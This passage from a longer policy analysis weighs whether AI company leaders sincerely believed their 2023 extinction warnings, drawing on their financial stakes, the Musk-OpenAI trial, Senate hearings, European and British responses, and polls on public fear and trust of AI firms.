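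Altman calls the holding a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", in the words quoted by Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. A sliver of OpenAI can still be a lot of money. Investors put the company's value at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, so even one ten-thousandth of it would have been worth about $85 million. (That fraction is only an illustration, since the size of his interest isn't public.)

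Altman doesn't appear to have received any shares since. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that OpenAI was discussing a 7 per cent stake for him, but in the Vanity Fair interview that Dina describes, published in October 2026, he confirmed that he held no direct equity. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Greg Brockman, who had urged Altman to take equity, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, while Altman's reported salary was about $76,000.

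Turning down shares ought to count in Altman's favour, yet he told Vanity Fair that it had been a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". He said most people don't think that way about money, and they seem to have wondered what else he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether it was power, Altman said that would be closer to the truth, and that he did the job because it was the most interesting and impactful one in the world. A warning that makes AI sound momentous also makes the head of an AI company sound important, even if he owns no shares.

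Altman can also gain from OpenAI's dealings with other companies. His wealth comes largely from investments such as Reddit, Stripe and Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Reddit sells OpenAI access to its users' posts, and Stripe handles payments in ChatGPT. After OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of such conflicts of interest. These conflicts complicate Altman's portrayal of himself as having almost nothing to gain, but they don't show whether he fears AI.

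Amodei also had a financial interest in his company. When he testified in July 2023, it had taken about $300 million from Google and ran its models in Google's data centres (Indianapolis Business Journal, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, 2023). His own share was worth something on paper, but nobody outside the company knew how much.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that he held 240,637,980 shares, including some options and shares he had yet to receive, and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them. At the offer price of $83, the sale would bring him about $280 million. The remaining shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. He and the other six founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their personal stakes to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega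 IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If he keeps the pledge and the price holds, he will have more than $4 billion left.

He has kept power as well as money. The seven founders jointly own a company that will cast 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic, and each founder has an equal say in how it votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

Hassabis is harder to assess. He made money when Google bought DeepMind, and he presumably gains when Alphabet does well. But Alphabet earns most of its income from advertising, so his fortune probably depends less than Amodei's on people's expectations of how powerful AI will become.

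These interests came after the beliefs, in most cases by years, so the interests can't have produced the beliefs. They may have done more to shape a different belief, that the right response to the danger was to build the technology first. A founder can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everybody and that his own company should therefore be at the frontier, but only the second belief can make him rich, so it is the one he has most reason to examine for wishful thinking.

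### What the Musk trial revealed

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's case against OpenAI, which was tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business.

The testimony about Altman's honesty was damaging. Bloomberg Government reports that former board members said they had removed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour relating to "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". The Mendocino Voice lists four former colleagues who testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them: Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman said he disagreed with them. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so."

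The trial testimony gives readers reason to trust Altman's word less. But the witnesses were describing how he treated his colleagues and board, not claiming that he faked a fear of AI. People who mislead their colleagues can still fear what they are building. Sutskever and Murati had signed the extinction statement themselves, and fear of AI probably made some colleagues object more strongly to being misled.

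Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman defended the change Musk complained of by arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He also testified that he had put $3.75 million of his own money into the nonprofit when it started. Altman could equally have made this argument because he feared AI and thought OpenAI should be the one to build it, or because he was ambitious and wanted a bigger company.

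The trial also raised doubts about Musk's motives. Altman told the jury that in 2017 Musk wanted complete control of OpenAI's proposed for-profit arm. Altman said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence that Musk had agreed by 2018 that the company probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in business, and his case is an example of how people who fear AI often also want to control it.

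Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict doesn't help answer whether the speakers believed their warnings. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to reach that finding, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advice and dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* (2026). The instructions on the jurors' form were to skip the remaining questions if they found the claims late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an article for Chinese lawyers, stresses.

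Musk said he would appeal, and asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could do so at once. When the Mondaq article appeared, some time after 10 August, she had not granted it and he had not formally appealed. Claims about competition, and OpenAI's claims against Musk, were still open, and the judge had appointed a mediator. Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over competition between chatbots, a case unrelated to what Altman believed about extinction. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a jury is due to hear it from 15 March 2027.

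### How much a warning reveals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. A costly signal is an action that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating. However large the loss, an action reveals nothing about sincerity if sincere and insincere speakers would lose and gain the same amounts by taking it, because both are equally likely to take it.

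Imagine 100 heads of AI companies, 50 of whom believe that AI could cause extinction. Suppose that 40 of the 50 believers would issue a public warning, and that 20 of the 50 non-believers would do the same because they expect to gain from it. Of the 60 who would warn, 40 are believers, so a warning raises the chance that a given speaker is a believer from 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

Now suppose that warning has serious enough drawbacks for non-believers that only 10 per cent of them would do it. Then 5 non-believers would warn, and the chance that someone who warns is a believer rises to 40 ÷ 45, or 89 per cent.

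| Non-believers who would warn | Believers and non-believers who warn | Chance that a speaker who warns believes it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 40 and 40 | 50 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 40 and 20 | 67 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 40 and 5 | 89 per cent |

These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate that people who argue over the executives' motives disagree about how often non-believers would give the same warning. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is excellent advertising will expect non-believers to warn as often as believers, and so will learn nothing from the warning about what the speaker believes. Someone who thinks it frightens off customers and invites regulation will expect few non-believers to warn, and so will take the warning as strong evidence that the speaker believes it. Most heads of large technology companies dismissed or avoided the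 subject, which weakly suggests that non-believers seldom found the warning worth imitating, though those companies also had less to gain from it.

A hearer's starting estimate of the speaker's sincerity matters as much as what the speaker gave up by issuing the warning. If a hearer had read Altman's 2015 essay and put the chance that he believed in the danger at 80 per cent, even the warning in the second row of the table, which required little sacrifice, would raise it to 89 per cent. Altman gave up nothing by writing the essay, but it is still some evidence of his sincerity because he had less to gain by pretending at the time.

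Signing the extinction statement is little evidence of belief, because it committed the signers to so little. Some of these men also made larger sacrifices, though it isn't always clear what those show about their beliefs. Altman gave up a fortune by refusing shares, but that suggests only that he wasn't mainly after money. Amodei took a real risk in 2021 by giving up a senior job at OpenAI, but an ambitious man with no fear of AI might have done the same to run his own company. His pledge to charity will be expensive if he keeps it, but a generous person who thought AI was safe could make the same pledge.

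It is easier to judge the sincerity of people who gave something up without starting a rival company. Hinton left Google partly so that he could speak freely, although at 75 he was near the end of his career. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic two months before its shares went on sale and then joined a protest outside its headquarters. A chief executive could send a comparable signal by holding back a profitable model and giving the danger as his reason. Their companies' later conduct would show whether any of the three did so.

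Even the 89 per cent is only the chance that the speaker believes his warning, not that the warning is true. All three men could be sincere and still be wrong.

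## How did lawmakers judge companies that asked to be regulated?

The senators who questioned Altman in May 2023 mostly trusted him, and some said so. They were much more suspicious of large technology companies, and several doubted that a new agency would stay independent of the companies it regulated. They broadly agreed that AI needed a law, but many cited the history of social media as their reason, and at least two had wanted new rules before Altman spoke.

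A lawmaker who hears a warning from the head of a company can accept any one of four claims without the others: that the speaker is honest, that the danger is real, that the problem needs a law, and that the law should include a particular measure. A senator might believe Altman is honest but find the idea of extinction absurd, or think he is a fraud and still vote for licences. Formal support, as Balzacq called it, comes only with the fourth claim, when a legislature votes on a measure.

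### Questions about Altman's motives

Dick Durbin told the witnesses on 16 May that he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He said many senators had built careers on the idea that the economy thrives when government keeps out of the way. He asked Christina Montgomery of IBM to explain the change. She replied that IBM needed people to trust the technology, a believable commercial reason.

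Lindsey Graham came closest to asking about motive outright when he asked why Altman was "so willing to have an agency". Altman answered that OpenAI had been clear about both the benefits and the dangers. Graham then gave a better argument himself, that ladders have to meet standards and people can sue the maker of a bad one. He didn't ask what OpenAI might gain from an agency.

Montgomery didn't want a new agency, and Graham told her he couldn't understand her position, given that AI might be the most transformative technology ever. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked her whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely". Graham was harder on the company that asked for less regulation than on the one that asked for more. Anyone worried about regulatory capture would have wanted him to press both companies.

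John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who could administer them. (Hendrix's transcript includes the offer but prints it under Kennedy's name.) Critics of regulatory capture fear something close to this, a regulated company helping to choose its regulators, but Kennedy moved on to money. Altman told him that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy found this interesting and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. He didn't ask about indirect interests, so Altman's holding through Y Combinator never came up.

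Booker had met Altman before the hearing and called him "a bit of a unicorn". He asked Altman to explain why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and had capped its investors' returns, then cut the answer short, saying it was all good and that he hoped more of it would get on the record. The question was friendly, but Booker was frightened by how few companies controlled so much of people's lives, and he noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman saw an advantage in having few leading developers, because the government would have fewer to watch. That point is fair, but it was also convenient for Altman, who ran one of those companies. He agreed that the leading companies needed "incredible scrutiny".

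Even if Booker was right to trust Altman, the senators still needed to know who could overrule him. Gary Marcus thought Altman's values had come across clearly that day, but warned that other people could buy a company like Altman's "and do what they like" with it. Marcus had already told the senators that OpenAI, which set out to work free of financial pressure, was now largely beholden to Microsoft.

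Blumenthal said at the end of the hearing that many industries claim to favour rules but dislike every rule proposed. He sensed that the willingness to be regulated in this case was "genuine and authentic". Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already tested that willingness a little by asking Altman to commit to not training models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman, who had been far more definite about licences for models that OpenAI had yet to build, didn't make the commitment. He said that creators deserved control over their work and that the OpenAI music program she had named was only a research release.

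One evasive answer doesn't prove Blumenthal wrong, since a careful executive might well refuse to settle a hard copyright question on the spot. But a rule that would affect a company's present business is a better test of its willingness to be regulated than a future rule, and the senators who praised Altman's attitude were mostly talking about future rules.

### Why the senators already wanted a law

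Senators kept returning to social media. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from being sued over most of what their users post, and Durbin said Congress had passed it to give a young industry room to grow. He thought its harmful results included child exploitation, bullying and online drug sales. Graham described a mother who complains to a company three times about an app that others are using to bully her child. The child dies, and she cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they wanted that to happen again.

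Altman's warning can't have produced all of this, because before any witness spoke, Blumenthal had listed the rules he wanted, including compulsory tests, limits on some uses, and liability for harm. Peter Welch of Vermont had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. The hearing fits well with the Copenhagen School's point that familiar threats are easier to present, but the threat the senators knew was Facebook. They already regretted not having regulated social media when Altman asked them to regulate AI.

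Lawmakers disagreed much more about whether to create an agency. Welch was convinced that the country needed one, and asked the witnesses what could go wrong with it. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules might look impressive, achieve nothing and "keep out the little players". Blumenthal worried that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger". He also said that Congress could create ten agencies, but if it didn't give them enough money and scientific expertise, the companies would easily outmaneuver them.

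Regulation could fail by keeping out newcomers or by creating a regulator too weak to restrain anybody. Exempting small companies would help with the first problem. Fixing the second would require well-paid scientists, who could earn more working for the companies they inspect.

Josh Hawley thought that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the developers. Marcus objected that this would make many lawyers rich and could take a decade. When Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it would.

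One advantage of lawsuits is that a company can't control them just by befriending a regulator. They suit harms such as a false accusation or bad medical advice, where someone can bring a case and show what happened. They are a poor remedy for human extinction because nobody would be left to sue, though the fear of being sued over smaller accidents might make a company more careful. Hawley's proposal made sense for the harms he was worried about at that hearing, which were lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections.

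### The July hearing

Blumenthal talked about extinction far more openly on 25 July than he had in May, when he took Altman's sentence about the end of humanity to be about employment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that their written testimony had reinforced the public's nightmares, and he listed "potentially even human extinction" among the dangers. He still worried about jobs. A few minutes later he said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and he called job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

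Blumenthal went on to describe a superhuman AI that might decide by itself to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He accepted the danger but described it as more imminent than the witnesses had, mistakenly thinking they all agreed that such a system was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI in biology, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though maybe not much longer. Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

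He had a smaller audience than in May. The record lists five senators as present in July, whereas thirteen had spoken at the first hearing, so we know very little about how most of the others would have reacted to the word "extinction". Much of the July discussion was about more immediate problems. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, and his colleagues asked about telephone scams, country music and where companies make their chips.

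Hawley, who spoke right after Blumenthal's opening, was confident that AI would be good for Google, Microsoft and Meta, but less confident that it would be good for Americans. Unlike Blumenthal, he thought "the true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were practically governments themselves.

Hawley first asked Amodei about Anthropic's ownership. Amodei couldn't remember Google's exact stake but guessed it was a low double-digit percentage. Hawley said the press had reported a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 per cent, which Amodei thought was broadly correct. When Hawley asked why nobody had announced the deal at the time, Amodei said he couldn't speak for Google. Hawley also asked whether Google planned to put Claude into its search engine, and Amodei said that wasn't happening at present. He added that Google had no seats on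 Anthropic's board and that the relationship was mainly about computer hardware.

When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained Claude to follow written principles, Hawley asked whether the company also told the model not to help massive companies make a profit. He said he appreciated Amodei's commitments, but that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology. Marcus had made the same objection more politely. It doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity, because Hawley could accept that Amodei meant what he said and still worry about Google.

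Kennedy had asked Altman about his pay, but nobody asked Amodei what he personally owned. This was odd because Amodei, unlike Altman, had a founder's stake in his company.

Hawley was just as interested in how the companies treated workers. He read from a Wall Street Journal article about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI, for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Amodei replied that Anthropic's training method reduced the need for such work, and that he believed its contractors' staff were mostly in the United States and Canada and earned more than California's minimum wage. Hawley was glad to hear it and said he wanted to hold Amodei to that.

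### What the two professors added

Bengio and Russell didn't run AI companies, so the senators could compare Amodei's advice with that of people who had less commercial interest in the outcome. The comparison helped Amodei on the important question of open models. Months before critics accused the leading companies of attacking open models out of self-interest, he told the senators that open models were on "a very dangerous path", though he thought the risks from those already released were fairly limited. If only Amodei had said this, a senator might have dismissed it as a complaint about a competitor. But Bengio, who had championed open software throughout his career, went further and suggested that the government could stop companies from releasing more large models openly.

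The professors' agreement shows that someone without Amodei's interest could reach the same conclusion, though it doesn't prove that his motives were pure. Blumenthal and Hawley were receptive to this conclusion, since they had already written to Meta about LLaMA. Blumenthal thought Meta's business decisions might have been driving its agenda.

On other questions, the professors were less helpful to the companies. Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. He wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show it would never do so again. He thought the risk of going out of business would give companies a strong reason to understand their own systems. Bengio argued that the organizations developing defences against out-of-control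 AI shouldn't be run for profit, because their only aim should be to protect humanity. This conflicted with Amodei's case for having a company like Anthropic at the frontier, but no senator asked the two men to debate it.

Blumenthal also returned to regulatory capture, saying that agencies often "become captive" of the industries they regulate and that this one was too important for that. He now wanted both an agency and, as a check on it, a right for private citizens to sue. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

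### Sunak and von der Leyen

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, eight days after Altman's Senate appearance and six days before the three men signed the extinction statement. In a joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Altman had avoided the word "existential" in front of the senators, but it appeared in this statement, which was issued in his name. The statement doesn't record who raised the subject.

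Sunak and the executives discussed mild remedies, namely voluntary actions by the companies and international cooperation. The British government described its approach as "agile", and the joint statement mentioned no licences or new laws. The executives agreed to work closely with a government taskforce on AI, which had £100 million in initial funding, and to help ensure that British policy kept pace with the technology. Sunak was treating them as partners, though he was unlikely to express any doubts about their motives in a joint statement.

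Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September, in her annual policy speech (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She attributed the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (ANSA, 2023). She thus grouped people who sold AI with people who studied it, and gave them all the authority of experts.

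She called for a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. The climate panel assesses evidence but doesn't license or forbid anything, so a similar panel for AI was a modest response to a risk of extinction. It would also have let the companies help assess their own products.

Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that von der Leyen did want a binding law and urged legislators to adopt the European Union's AI Act quickly. But the Commission had proposed the act in 2021, long before the extinction statement, so she was using the warning to support an existing proposal. In the same speech, she announced a plan to open Europe's high-performance computers to AI companies. A politician may want both safer AI and more European AI without quite contradicting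 herself, but leaders don't usually respond to a threat to survival this way.

### Who accepted what

The table covers what each politician said or signed in 2023.

| | The speakers | The danger | The need for a law | Specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Found their willingness genuine | Extinction, along with lost jobs | Yes | Licences, an agency, a right to sue |
| Hawley | Polite to them, suspicious of their backers | Corporate power, manipulation, lost jobs | Yes | A right to sue; licences from September |
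| Sunak | Treated them as partners | "Existential threats", among others | None mentioned with the three executives | Voluntary action, a taskforce |
| Von der Leyen | Cited them among the experts | Extinction | Yes, one already under negotiation | The AI Act, a global panel |

Politicians who named the gravest danger did not always support the strongest measures. Hawley showed little interest in extinction and was very suspicious of the companies' investors, but he supported tougher rules than those Sunak discussed with the executives. His suspicion may have contributed to that support, since people who distrust a company have a reason to regulate it.

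The extinction warning seems to have succeeded most with Sunak and von der Leyen, who both put its language into official texts. But it's hard to find an exceptional measure in either leader's response. Most governments would have accepted voluntary cooperation and a panel of experts without any mention of extinction.

### What became of the licensing plan

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework for an AI law in early September 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts under headings that don't mention extinction: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal responsibility for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

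A framework from two senators would have required companies to register with an oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body would have had enforcement powers, and private citizens would have had a right to sue. The framework would also have used export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from hostile countries.

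Most of this had come up at the hearings. Altman had asked for licences for the most capable models, Montgomery had wanted rules for high-risk uses, Hawley had wanted lawsuits, and Amodei had told the senators to secure the supply chain. The senators had probably heard many of these ideas elsewhere too, so the witnesses may not have supplied them. The senators also included measures OpenAI hadn't asked for. Altman had wanted licences for future systems approaching AGI, but a rule for high-risk uses could also cover fairly ordinary models, and he had been much less enthusiastic about lawsuits than about licences. This counts a little against the idea that the companies had captured the two senators.

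Blumenthal called the framework the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections against AI. He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework was only an outline, and a bill based on it would have had to define a "sophisticated" model, which Altman had found difficult when Ossoff asked him where to draw the line.

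Congress had not enacted the framework a year later. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still classed it as a proposal, based on a copy from September 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley had accepted the need for a law and agreed on specific measures, which is more than most audiences did, but two senators can't give Congress's formal support.

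Hassabis and Amodei were still asking for oversight in the summer of 2026, but the response was sometimes less friendly than it had been in 2023. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, while he was working for the White House, and repeated the charge in August 2026. He was one adviser and can't represent American politicians in general, but his charge was harsher than anything the senators had said to Altman in May 2023, when Graham scolded IBM for not wanting a regulatory agency.

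## How did the public judge the warnings and the people who gave them?

Most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, and by most measures they also distrusted the companies building it. People can believe in the danger without trusting those who describe it, though headlines often treat the two judgements as one. A voter who fears extinction may think Altman is helping to cause it.

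### Did people accept the danger in 2023?

Many people were worried before the executives signed their warning. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults online from 9 to 15 May 2023, finishing the day before Altman's Senate hearing. According to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), 61 per cent agreed that AI posed risks to humanity, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure. Seventy per cent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60 per cent of those who had voted for Joe Biden.

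This result does not show how many respondents expected AI to cause extinction. Someone who expects fake videos to ruin elections might accept that AI is a risk to humanity without thinking that anyone will die. Reuters also described the 61 per cent as believing that AI "could threaten civilisation", which is a stronger claim than saying it poses risks.

Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed American adults about the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June, starting three days after it appeared. It used answers from 2,407 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and adjusted the results to match the population's age, education, politics and other characteristics. It estimated that 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

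People could agree with the extinction statement without worrying much about AI from day to day. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68 per cent of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all in their daily lives about the harm AI might do, compared with 71 per cent in its mid-April poll. Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came between the two polls, so either the warnings hadn't reached most people or hadn't made them much more anxious.

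People could disagree with the statement without thinking that AI was safe. Rethink Priorities' follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that 36 per cent of those who disagreed mentioned that other priorities were more important, and many of them named climate change. Because the statement is about how AI risk ranks among other priorities, a person who thinks AI might well cause extinction, but that climate change is more urgent, could reasonably disagree with it.

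### How the wording moves the answers

Rethink Priorities asked people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. About as many people supported it as agreed with it, but only 22 per cent opposed it, while 26 per cent disagreed. More people chose the neutral answer when asked about support. The effect is small, and other changes in wording make a much bigger difference.

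The extinction question is the clearest example of how the form of a question can change the answers. In April, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from verbal descriptions of the likelihood, and estimated that 66 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage, and estimated that only 13 per cent would say there was no chance at all. Few people can have changed their minds that much in seven weeks. Many of those who would call a risk "not at all likely" would probably also put it at 1 per cent, which was the most common answer in June. The polls also covered different periods, the next 10 and 50 years in April and the years up to 2100 in June.

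The June answers also show why an average can mislead. The mean estimate was 26 per cent, but half the population would have given 15 per cent or less. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 100, the mean is nearly 11 per cent, which none of them believes. A headline could have truthfully put Americans' estimate of the chance of extinction at 26 per cent, 15 per cent or 1 per cent.

Pollsters can also get larger numbers by removing the middle option. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, 83 per cent of respondents chose slower when they had to say whether progress in AI should go faster or slower. Earlier in the same survey, when they could answer "not sure", 50 per cent agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". The stronger wording of that statement probably also reduced agreement.

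Agreement with the extinction statement varied between groups, even when the wording was identical. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it, 11 points more than Rethink Priorities had estimated for all adults in June. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. This lower figure is consistent with Rethink Priorities' finding that disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, although it still expected a majority of that age group to support the statement.

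### Fear in 2025 and 2026

Later pollsters mostly asked about the danger itself rather than whether it should be a priority. Yahoo News and YouGov questioned 1,770 adults in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, and Jain (2026) reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Politico and Quinnipiac University published polls in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. The table compares these polls with one that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023.

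| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76 per cent |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53 per cent |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 per cent |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63 per cent |
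| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73 per cent |

These polls can't show whether fear rose or fell, because each asked a different question. The drop from 53 to 27 per cent is especially hard to take at face value, because Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. The drop more likely came from differences in the two polls' samples and answer options, or from people taking "destroy humanity" as less final than "go extinct". More people will say that something could happen, or that it concerns them, than that it is likely.

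Politico's 63 per cent combines three answers. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The first two groups make up only 37 per cent. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the result as most Americans "buying" what AI leaders had told them. But people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified, and they may have got the idea from Hinton, Coxon or a film.

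In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Amodei had presented the dangers to the Senate in a similar order, with misuse first and loss of control later. Americans may worry more about misuse only because it is easier to imagine.

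Few people treated extinction as a political emergency. Only 6 per cent of The Argument's respondents put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI as a top issue. Jain's headline described this group as people who "don't care", which is harsh, since someone with a sick parent and rising rent might fear AI and still choose health care and the cost of living. But a senator who reads such a poll will conclude that few votes depend on AI. In Balzacq's terms, the public gave the warnings a good deal of moral support but put little pressure on legislators to add formal support.

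### Did people trust the company leaders?

The AI Policy Institute reported that 82 per cent of voters in its poll didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, which is the best-known early figure on trust. YouGov surveyed the 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) also reported that 56 per cent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 per cent opposed one.

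The AI Policy Institute campaigns on this issue. In the press release announcing the results, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it said it wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers into acting. YouGov is an established polling company, but a campaigning group chooses which questions to ask and which results to put first. The release also carelessly gave the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 per cent in one place and 86 per cent in another.

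Three days after YouGov finished, Ipsos asked 1,000 adults a similar question and got a much more favorable response. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that 48 per cent trusted technology companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, while 42 per cent did not. Several companies had just made voluntary promises at the White House, but only 32 per cent of respondents were familiar with them.

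The two results are compatible, because people can trust a company to act carefully and still object to it regulating itself. In the Ipsos poll, 71 per cent also wanted Congress to turn the voluntary commitments into law, so at least 19 per cent must have both trusted the companies and wanted a law. For them, supporting regulation didn't mean doubting anyone's honesty. Altman could have cited either poll to support his Senate testimony, in which he too had asked for outside regulation.

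Later surveys by organizations that were not campaigning found more distrust than Ipsos had, but less than the 82 per cent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In it, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Even more, 67 per cent, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so Americans who say they want regulation are often asking for it from an institution they trust less than the companies.

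Gallup found that the share of people who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023, the year of the warnings, to 31 per cent in 2025, then fell to 27 per cent in 2026. The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 29, from 30 to 20 per cent. The question covers every business, including banks and supermarkets that merely use AI, so the trend is weak evidence about trust in the three companies in particular.

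Trust in the companies has also become more partisan. Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024, but by 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies, against 53 per cent of Republicans. Over the same two years, the gap between the parties' ratings of OpenAI's reputation widened from 1 point to 12, according to the Axios Harris poll (Axios, 2026). But in Politico's poll, Trump's voters and Kamala Harris's were about equally likely to fear that AI would destroy humanity. If people's trust in the companies had depended mainly on whether they believed the warnings, trust and fear would probably have moved together.

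Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that people distrusted AI companies' use of AI, but distrusted some other institutions' use of it more. The polling company subtracted the share who distrusted an institution's use of AI from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored minus 14, large technology companies minus 18, news organizations minus 22 and Hollywood minus 27. On this measure, people trusted themselves, their relatives and their friends, but no institution.

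### What young adults thought of Altman and Amodei

In the summer of 2026, CNBC and the Generation Lab, a research company, asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly. Most respondents distrusted all nine. TechSpot reports that 31 per cent trusted Altman and 24 per cent trusted Amodei. Gizmodo reports that about 75 per cent distrusted each of them, which is too high for Altman if 31 per cent trusted him. Hassabis doesn't seem to have been on the list.

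By Gizmodo's figures, young adults distrusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella the least of those leaders. He had said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fear of an AI takeover hysterical, did slightly better than Amodei. Amodei's warnings don't appear to have made young adults trust him more.

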